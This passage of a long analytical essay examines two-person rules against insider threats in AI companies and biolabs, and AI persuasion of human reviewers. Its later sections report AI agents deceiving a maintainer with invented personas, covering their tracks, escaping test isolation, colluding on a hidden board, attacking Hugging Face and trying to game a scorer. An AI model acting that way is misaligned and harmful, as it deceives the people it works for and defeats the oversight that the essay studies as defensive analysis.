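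Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Another Anthropic employee said the scenario was out of scope because people with authorized access at a cloud provider were insiders too. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who worked at Anthropic. He read the exclusion as covering perhaps 50 to 100 people, whereas the company's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted the larger figure and said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, not everyone with access to the machines. He did not know why the policy used the broader wording.

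The difference matters even if defectors are rare. At the 0.1% defection rate used earlier, the chance of at least one defector rises from 9.5% in a group of 100 to 92% in a group of 2,500. The risk of theft is lower than 92% because most of those 2,500 people could not extract the weights alone, but a company still needs to know which people its exclusion covers. Three months later, Anthropic's risk report repeated the wording that the company's employee had been unable to explain.

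Another commenter raised a problem that applies however "insider" is defined. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot vouch for its defenses against employees with access can be less sure of stopping a gang that has stolen one of their accounts. Requiring a second signer helps, provided that the gang cannot take over a second account or make its request look routine.

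### Which acts need a second person

Copying the weights is only one way to help a misaligned AI. An insider could also alter its training, switch off the system that watches it, or give it permissions that let it do the rest. The published controls at Anthropic differ a good deal from one act to the next:

| Act | Published control | Who might still do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A second employee approves temporary access; limits on outgoing data | Holders of any remaining standing access; anyone with an exception |
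| Changing training code | Extra review for "some changes" in the most sensitive code; automated review of infrastructure changes | Unclear, because Anthropic does not list the changes that need a second human |
| Disabling monitoring | Extra review for some changes to security code | Unclear; some work is not monitored at all |
| Giving an AI new permissions | Restrictions on the most autonomous agents; further controls under construction in August 2026 | Unclear, possibly an ordinary user of internal agents |
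| Entering a server hall | Security requirements for cloud providers | Depends on the provider |

Anthropic also requires cryptographic signatures on code changes and assigns critical files to particular teams. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra reviews do not slow engineers too much. Claude therefore takes part in a check that might one day have to catch changes made on behalf of an AI model.

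Anthropic's training environments offer a rare look at how such reviews work in practice. These environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practices, and a flawed one can teach it to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people decided what to do about them. The August post reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. Nobody has suggested bad intent, but a defector could have dismissed a warning in the same way to keep a harmful environment in training, and it would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

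A defector may not need to switch off the monitoring either. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to a security blogger's commentary (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a section of the same document on a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

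Permissions for AI agents may be the biggest gap. An employee who grants an agent broad access can do as much damage as one who copies the weights, and the request may look like ordinary work. In August 2026, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls might be default settings or warnings, which would hardly slow someone acting on purpose. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company about unanswered questions, apparently including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which permissions most need a second signer.

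### Other companies, standards and laws

OpenAI described a similar rule in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a June 2024 post. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, included a security level called "lockdown of unilateral access." At that level, nobody outside the core research team could access a raw model alone, though the company could grant exceptions for business needs. The rule restricted the people who needed the weights least, and the framework didn't restrict the core team until higher levels.

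Meta and xAI described their security in more general terms in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta said it would limit access to a model it rated high-risk to a core research team. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aimed for security that could stop a motivated non-state thief. Restricting access to a small team reduces the number of possible defectors but does not prevent one of them from acting alone.

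Many of these frameworks borrow from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by which attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. This rough judgment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 because RAND's level 3 includes insider threats, while ASL-3, despite sharing the number, excludes the insiders with the most access.

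Work on the highest levels of security has concentrated on isolating computers from outside networks. Anthropic (2026) said in its safety roadmap in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to comparable physical security. An isolated network blocks a remote thief but not an employee who walks out with a drive, so physical controls, including two-person rules for the computer rooms, become more important as the network becomes safer.

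Laws and official codes have so far left the method to the companies. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, calls for protections against insiders, including background checks and training to recognize and report insider threats. It also treats theft or sabotage by the model itself as an insider threat, which is unusual and sensible. None of these measures is a two-person rule, although training people to report attempts to recruit them should raise r, the reporting rate in the earlier recruiting model.

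California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties." A company can comply by describing a two-person rule or another safeguard. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is no more specific. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

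### Technicians, administrators and contractors

Most AI models run in data centers that the developer's own employees rarely enter. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protection against insider threats, and approval before anyone deploys a model.

Data center staff have different kinds of access. A technician can touch the machines but usually has no password for them. A cloud administrator may control thousands of machines remotely without ever seeing one. If neither can read a model's weights alone, this division of labor works as a separation of duties.

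Some hardware is meant to remove the administrator's access altogether. In the LessWrong dispute, a commenter said that Amazon's Nitro System has no login or maintenance mode that would let even the most privileged Amazon employee read a customer's data. The commenter quoted a review by the security company NCC Group, which found "no gaps" that would undermine this claim. Anthropic's research describes a related approach called confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted, and a machine receives the key only after a chip has verified that the machine is running approved software.

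Habryka replied that such protections have a poor record against people with physical access to the hardware. He thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack could get the unencrypted weights. Later research supports part of this. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a processor and its memory. The attack did not target Nitro, and it requires time alone with an opened server. Amazon's design therefore protects well against a rogue administrator but less well against a rogue technician.

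A two-person rule at the rack is the obvious complement, because a technician can't easily attach such a device while a colleague watches. The colleague has to stay at the same rack, which the NSA failed to ensure, and know what a normal repair looks like. If one technician worked for the data center and the other for the AI developer, no single boss could order both to cooperate.

That would matter for the threat Habryka had in mind, an executive who directs both technicians and administrators. He estimated a chance of about 6% that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. A critic replied that the chance was close to zero, because executives would risk prison and permanent damage to the company. Neither had data, but the critic's argument is stronger when applied to ordinary commercial theft. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a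 comparison. It shows that large companies sometimes commit serious crimes, but Volkswagen was not stealing from a customer with its own lawyers and security staff.

Anthropic is now building its own data centers and running more of its software directly on the machines, without a cloud provider's layer in between. It will have to supply itself some of the protections it could previously get from a cloud provider. In October 2026 it added physical security and platform security to a list of improvements, and it aims to complete a "strong majority" of those improvements by July 2027.

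Contractors and customers have caused breaches. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light in April 2026, in which a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access was open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed it within a day of an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so a two-person rule covering only the weights would not have applied.

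### What outsiders have checked

Almost everything known about these controls comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Outside auditors also reviewed the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. The certifications and the review are better evidence than a blog post, but the public cannot learn from them how often second signers refuse, how many exceptions exist, or whether anyone has tried to get a bad request approved.

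The current policy adds a third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, but the review does not cover the results. Such a reviewer could confirm that a company wrote its report on time without testing the door to a server room. Inspectors found the NSA's unlocked racks by trying to open them. An equivalent test for an AI company would be to send second signers a few hundred planted requests, as suggested earlier, and publish the share they approved.

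### When the defector runs the company

A two-person rule offers little protection against a defector who can dismiss the second signer. An executive can approve an exception, order engineers to change the rule, or replace a colleague who refuses to sign. In Pedersen's terms, the rule is then a human safeguard that depends on the person it is supposed to restrain.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why AI could make this problem worse. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom could refuse. Once AI systems can do that work, a leader may need hardly anyone. They describe three dangers: an AI workforce that obeys one leader, models with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Control over training code matters most for secret loyalties, because one person who can change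 that code without review might build in a loyalty that every later copy of the model would carry.

The argument concerns human plotters, but a misaligned AI could exploit the same weakness. It might persuade a chief executive that lifting a restriction would save the company from a rival. The executive would then in effect be a defector without intending harm, and could lift the restriction without a second insider's agreement.

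Anthropic's policy recommends that companies restrict and monitor insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, which Anthropic thinks could happen as early as 2027. This advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the recommendation, but he overstates it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when he reads the policy as saying that security must now protect against insiders.

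It plans to use surveillance internally. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by human insiders and AI systems. Such records could deter an executive who fears exposure, but they do not stop an act in progress, and a leak of model weights cannot be reversed.

Final decisions about risk at Anthropic need approval from two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer is a member of staff and so presumably junior to the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, are told of these decisions afterwards. They must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks. This arrangement covers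 decisions to develop or release a model, not requests to copy one.

A stronger rule would give the power to approve waivers to someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as a trustee or an outside evaluator. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. One of them could hold a share of the key that unlocks an exception, without access to the weights. Davidson and colleagues also favor rules that bind a company's leaders, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems among several institutions. Each remedy adds people who could leak secrets, and an outsider who does not understand a technical request will be easy to deceive.

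Two-person controls can be affordable, although cost is the usual objection to them. If employees make 200 requests a day and each takes a colleague five minutes to check, the checking takes about 17 hours a day, or the work of two full-time employees. A company with thousands of staff can easily afford that. Carefully reviewing every change to the training code would cost far more, so companies have good reason to reserve such review for changes that could do lasting harm.

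Delay is the harder objection to answer. If a training run fails at 3 a.m., thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until a second person approves the repair, and executives who believe they are in a race will mind the lost hours. Companies can accept delays when they are worried enough. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. But it did so for only a few months, and a two-person rule has to stay in force for years, even when nothing seems to be going wrong.

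Some of the delay from two-person controls is avoidable. One person should be able to pause a model or cut off its access without a second approval, since a veto over an emergency shutdown can be dangerous. For urgent repairs, a company could keep a second signer on call from a different chain of command. Any exception could expire after a few hours and be reported automatically to the board, so an executive who wanted a permanent one would have to keep asking the board, which could refuse.

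## Two-person controls in biological laboratories and gene synthesis

Model weights are so large that limiting outgoing data can slow a thief. Laboratories have no such protection for dangerous microbes, because a thief can grow a large quantity from a small sample. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the U.S. government, pointed out in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that this makes accurate inventories much harder to keep for microbes than for nuclear or chemical materials. Biological laboratories therefore depend heavily on the trustworthiness of the people they let in, and the best-known failure probably involved only one such person.

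### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two U.S. senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone.

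Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and controlled. In the weeks of the mailings, 14 people had access to the high-containment rooms where he kept it, but his hours there differed from the others'. From January to July 2001 he averaged about 75 minutes a month in those rooms outside normal working hours. This rose to 11 hours in August, 31 in September and 16 in October, then fell to 3 in December. He went in alone on three consecutive nights before the first mailing and eight before the second. Checks on laboratory mice explained a small part of this time, and he could give no scientific reason for the rest.

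Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court ever tested this evidence. In February 2011, a National Academies committee concluded that it could not determine the spores' origin from the scientific evidence alone, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The FBI and the department replied that they had never relied on the science alone. But the rest of the case, including the night work, was circumstantial, and investigators had previously spent years suspecting another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him.

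### What a second person would have changed

If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, a rule against working alone would have made his preparations much harder. He would have needed an accomplice, or a colleague who watched him for many hours without understanding what he was doing.

Pedersen found documents suggesting that the institute already had some form of two-person control, which Ivins got around. This is hard to reconcile with an account broadcast by WUSF (2008) that the institute added even door locks and armed guards only after the anthrax letters. Whatever the written rules were, nobody made Ivins bring a colleague when he worked at night.

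Such a rule need not have taken much staff time. Accompanying Ivins on all his off-hours visits from January to July would have taken a colleague about nine hours, plus the time to change clothes and shower. If all 14 people with access had worked as many off-hours as he did in those months, their companions would have spent about four hours a week in total. In September, Ivins would have had to ask colleagues to accompany him for 31 hours, and they might have wondered why he needed so much time in the laboratory.

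Companions are more likely to notice a problem if each one judges the work afresh. Suppose a companion has a 30% chance of noticing it on a given night. If a different companion comes on each of the eight nights, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^8, or about 6%. If the same person comes every night and keeps believing any false explanation they accepted on the first, the chance that they miss it stays close to 70%.

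Ivins could probably have explained himself well, since he was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers and had helped investigators early in the case. His two laboratory technicians were mistaken about his main stock of spores. One thought it had run out, the other thought she was adding to it, and neither could describe the flask. Either technician would have satisfied a rule that required only a second person in the room.

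A two-person rule would also have done little to stop him from taking a small sample during ordinary work. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, judged in *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009) that a second person would very likely detect somebody preparing an agent for use as a weapon, but that even an honest second person would probably not prevent the theft of a sample.

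A record of who worked together can at least help an investigation afterwards. Ivins had sent spores from the same flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest. Investigators ruled out its staff partly because nobody there had ever been alone with the material. People worked late on only four nights, each time in a different pair.

### What American laboratories must do now

The United States regulates the most dangerous microbes and toxins as "select agents." Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, and everyone with access must pass an FBI check against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. They must renew this approval at least every three years. Since 2012, the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse have been subject to stricter rules, under a category called Tier 1.

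For Tier 1 agents, the employer must also assess people's suitability before giving them access and continually afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behavior, including their own. The official responsible for the program must specifically approve anyone who enters outside normal hours. Ivins's night visits would now need this approval, but the official could still let him in alone.

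Federal rules require a second person mainly for people who have not passed the check:

| Who is in the room | Does a federal rule require a second person? |
|---|---|
| A cleaner, repairer or visitor without approval who could reach a select agent | Yes, an approved escort who stays throughout |
| An approved scientist working with an ordinary select agent | No |
| An approved scientist working with a Tier 1 agent | Not in general, even at night |

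The escort rule protects against outsiders, but each laboratory decides whether an approved scientist may work alone. The World Health Organization's 2004 biosafety manual went further and advised that nobody work alone at the highest level of containment. The advice was meant to protect against accidents, but it also means that a scientist's work has a witness.

The American system therefore relies mostly on choosing the right people, which failed in Ivins's case. According to PBS, a psychological report found that he had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army hired him in 1980 and should not have received a security clearance. In *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008), the Federation of American Scientists relayed a report that he kept his clearance and laboratory access until July 10, 2008, while the FBI suspected him. The Army issued stricter rules that month,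 the day before he died. They listed arrogance, inflexibility and mood swings among the traits that could disqualify someone, which shows how vague such screening can be.

NSABB found little evidence that psychological tests, credit checks or security clearances could identify people who would misuse an agent. It was more impressed by the FBI check, which fewer than 1% of applicants failed, and took this low rate as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people. But the rate may also be low because the check covers the wrong things. Debt and emotional instability, for example, are not grounds for refusal.

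### Why two-person presence stayed optional

Several official and scientific groups considered a two-person rule after Ivins's death, and most opposed making it mandatory. At an NSABB public meeting in April 2009, there was little support for such a rule as either a safety or a security measure. The main complaint was that small laboratories did not have the staff for it.

The Defense Science Board estimated that ensuring coverage for a two-person rule could take up to four people for each procedure and location. Each would need training, medical clearance and often vaccination, and could do little useful work while watching. Adding staff would also add people who could become insider threats, the same risk that Sagan saw in adding guards.

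In *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson et al., 2009), the directors of the main American biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest viruses, argued that the rule could make their work more dangerous. Many researchers in these laboratories wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The directors warned that a colleague who was there only to watch would add stress, distraction and time pressure, which lead to mistakes. They still wanted two people for some risky tasks, such as handling monkeys, working on ladders or training new staff.

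The directors offered no accident figures to support the warning, and they would have had to pay for the rule. They also objected that two or more people usually work near each other anyway, so the rule would mostly affect evenings, weekends and holidays. But Ivins did his unexplained work in 2001 at those times. A rule limited to those hours would cover work like his and put an extra person at risk less often than a rule that always applied.

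Both the directors and the Defense Science Board preferred cameras. A camera can run all night without exposing anyone to a virus, and a defector can see when a companion looks away but cannot tell when somebody is watching a screen. But the Board judged that neither cameras nor the two-person rule worked well as laboratories then used them. The guards watching the screens were not experts in laboratory work, and most laboratories kept recordings for only 30 to 45 days.

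Forty-five days may be too short a time to keep camera recordings. In January 2009, a researcher left Canada's national microbiology laboratory with 22 vials of biological material, which he said he wanted for his next job. Pedersen recounts that the laboratory learned of the loss nearly four months later, when American customs officers found the vials in his car. A camera system that kept recordings for 45 days would have erased the footage of the theft by then.

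European specialists agreed with the Americans about the rule but had less confidence in cameras. In *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009) thought video could help against theft and unauthorized entry but was of very limited use for checking that people handled pathogens properly. They wanted each laboratory to assess the risk of an activity and then decide whether it needed two people. This approach is sensible for preventing accidents but less convincing for security if the scientist who proposes an experiment also describes its risks.

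The reviews had more influence on other rules. In 2009, NSABB and a National Research Council committee both recommended that the government separate the most dangerous agents from the rest, and it did so by creating Tier 1. NSABB opposed a national reliability program on the nuclear model because such a program might drive good scientists out of the field. The board considered the two-person rule again in a later report. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the board did not recommend the rule for broad use and left the choice to each institution.

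NSABB also argued that, judging by history, the insider threat was probably very small. Such attacks have been rare, but a single one can do enormous harm. The 2001 anthrax letters put about 10,000 people on preventive antibiotics and closed a Washington mail center for two years. A two-person rule limited to night work and the few activities closest to making a weapon would answer most of the cost objections, and none of these reviews showed that it would be unworkable.

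### DNA by mail order

All these rules apply to dangerous material that is already in a laboratory. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send them. Scientists use this DNA in ordinary research, such as work on vaccines and crops, but a malicious customer might order the DNA of a dangerous organism.

Careful companies check both the order and the customer, which creates a form of separation of duties:

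1. A researcher chooses a sequence and places the order. At many institutions, a biosafety committee has to approve the research first.
2. The company's software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist at the company examines it and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. If doubts remain, the company can ask the customer's institution to confirm that it knows about the work.

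In practice, an order may involve hardly anyone but the customer. If the software finds nothing, the order may go through without a specialist seeing it. The institution's step is also the most easily skipped, because a biosafety committee approves a project and may never see the orders placed under it.

Asking the customer's institution adds little if the company's specialist accepts a letter that the customer may have written. The company can make the check more independent by finding the biosafety officer's contact details itself.

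### Who has to screen

At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders.

The United States uses research funding to promote screening of gene synthesis orders. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version, leaving researchers and companies unsure which requirements would apply. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require screening by law. Separate rules already require anyone who possesses genetic material capable of producing certain select-agent viruses to register, but they do not require companies to check every order.

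Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding screening duties, which would apply only if the European Parliament and the member states adopted the law.

Most screening has therefore been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen both orders and customers, and the consortium has long said that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. This is an industry figure for capacity, so the share of companies that screen could be much lower. It is also a poor measure of safety, because a malicious customer can seek out the companies with the weakest checks. This is the main argument for legally requiring all companies to screen.

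### Machines that replace the second signer

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The customer then also does the provider's job, which removes the separation between the two roles unless the manufacturer restores it. For example, the machine could send each sequence to an outside screening service and start only after the service approves it. Under both the American framework and the British guidance, manufacturers should check who buys these machines.

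A laboratory could add its own second signer by requiring a biosafety officer to approve any flagged job before it runs. As with any software control, this would work only if the researcher could not switch off the requirement or create a second account. Manufacturers also need to know when a machine changes hands, because a check on the first buyer does not cover the next one.

In automated laboratories, sometimes called cloud laboratories, robots carry out experiments that customers send over the internet. This removes the technician who, in an ordinary laboratory, handles the samples and may ask why anyone wants a strange experiment. An employee who loads trays for a robot may see only barcodes and not know what the experiment is.

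AI systems already design experiments for such laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of protein-production experiments, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried out. People still prepared materials and supervised the system. The project had a harmless purpose, but it showed that designing an experiment and carrying it out no longer have to be done by humans.

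DNA screening rules do not settle who should approve a remote experiment. The lab operator could require a named person at the customer's institution to take responsibility for each project, and have its own biologist review any project that might involve a dangerous organism. Reviewing every routine experiment would defeat the purpose of automation, so the operator would have to decide in advance which requests need human review. An AI that submitted the request should have no part in that decision.

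### How many people it takes

The number of people who must knowingly help depends on the route. The counts below cover only getting the material or having an experiment done. Using the result to cause harm would take further skill and equipment, and perhaps more people.

| Where the act takes place | People who must knowingly take part | Others who must be deceived or fail to notice |
|---|---|---|
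| Regulated laboratory that lets approved staff work alone | One | Possibly nobody at the time; later, whoever reviews logs or recordings |
| Regulated laboratory that enforces two-person presence | Two, or one with an inattentive or deceived partner | The partner, if honest |
| DNA company that screens | One customer | The company's specialist, if the software flags the order; the institution, if the company asks |
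| DNA company or benchtop machine without screening | One | Nobody |
| Automated laboratory without human review | One, or possibly none if an AI controls the account | Nobody before the experiment runs |

Only the control in the second row can require two knowing participants. With screening, an attack still needs only one defector, but there are more people who might refuse the order. This can still be a strong defense, because the company's specialist has no personal tie to the customer and a defector cannot choose who reviews the order.

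The last row differs most from the others for an AI that cannot act physically. In a regulated laboratory, the AI needs help from at least one insider. At an automated laboratory that accepts its orders without review, it might need no knowing accomplice for the experiment itself, because the employees who load the machines would have no reason to think they were helping it. Requiring a second signer there would add little protection unless the laboratory first required one person to understand and approve the request.

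## Evidence on AI systems that face a human reviewer

Even if an automated laboratory had a person approve every order, an AI would only need to deceive that person, who would not have to be a defector. Experiments on persuasion, two security incidents in July 2026 and records of software reviews give some evidence on how reliable human reviewers are.

### Persuasion by text

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 volunteers held 18,978 conversations. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

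In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each volunteer to a human or an AI, and nobody told the volunteer which. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

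| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching improved their results by only one point, which could be chance.

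The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Volunteers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

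In the fourth experiment, volunteers received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the volunteers again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Volunteers from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

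### From a donation to a crime

Giving to charity is legal, most people approve of it, and here it cost at most a pound that the donor had just received. An employee who copies model weights for an AI risks prison and may believe that many people will be hurt. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher. Nobody appears to have measured the difference, and an experiment that asked people to commit a serious crime would be hard to justify ethically.

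The results therefore cannot be used to set the numbers in the earlier recruiting model. A 13-point shift in average opinion does not measure the share of employees who would accept a recruiter's approach. The volunteers had also chosen to take part, and they had no security office where they could report an approach. Even so, an AI recruiter would need to persuade only one or two people, not the average employee, and it may be able to talk to thousands.

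The volunteers talked to strangers, and the researchers caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. This could help an honest colleague who argues against the AI. But an employee may come to trust an AI system after working with it every day for a year. It is still unknown whether the persuasive effect accumulates over repeated conversations.

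The experiments are more informative about deceived signers. A signer who thinks a transfer is a routine backup does not think approving it is a crime, so the AI only has to change a belief, as it did with the policy proposals. Unlike the volunteers, signers can often check a request against records the AI did not supply. An employer can also remove part of the AI's advantage by accepting only short requests in a fixed form and keeping the AI out of any discussion about whether to approve them. These limits would not make the AI harmless, because even the slowed version was about as persuasive as a coached debater.

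### A software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real reviewer. AISI was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated computer networks, and ran its challenge 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent.

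That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, where a maintainer had to approve changes from outsiders. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

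The agent was trying to complete its assigned challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave agents the false impression that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The case shows that an ordinary reviewer can withstand an AI that poses as several people. The approval rule mattered because it let the maintainer withhold approval. In the xz case, by contrast, the attacker had already gained the right to publish releases alone. The agent was trying to deceive the maintainer, not recruit an accomplice, so if the maintainer had given in, the attack would have succeeded without any human defector.

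One refusal is very little evidence of how often reviewers refuse. Even if maintainers approved four out of five such changes, a single attempt would still fail one time in five. This maintainer also had advantages that many second signers lack, because the code was available to read, the request came from strangers, and other people could see the discussion. Someone who approves temporary access to model weights may see only a plausible reason from a colleague they work with every day.

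AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agent also tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run malicious code, so replacing the human reviewer with an AI would still have left the agent a reviewer to target.

### Intrusions without an accomplice

Earlier that month, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, got online, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

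OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the long records.

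Neither account describes a human who knowingly helped. No agent needed a person's approval for the intrusion, so a two-person rule for OpenAI's staff would not have prevented it.

A hacking route that bypasses people limits how much a two-person rule can reduce the overall risk, even if the rule works perfectly elsewhere. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of succeeding by hacking alone and, independently, a 10% chance of succeeding through an insider. Its overall chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If a two-person rule cuts the insider route from 10% to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 21%. Reducing it much further requires better computer security.

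A second signer could still help with human decisions that open such a route. AISI's staff chose to give their agents internet access, and a second signer might have objected. One from the same team would probably have agreed, though, because open access was common in such tests and AISI says it failed to reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. At OpenAI, the agents gained access by exploiting flaws, so there was no such decision to approve.

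Better reporting might have helped more. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and tests resumed after they fixed the immediate problems.

### When AI writes the code and reviews it

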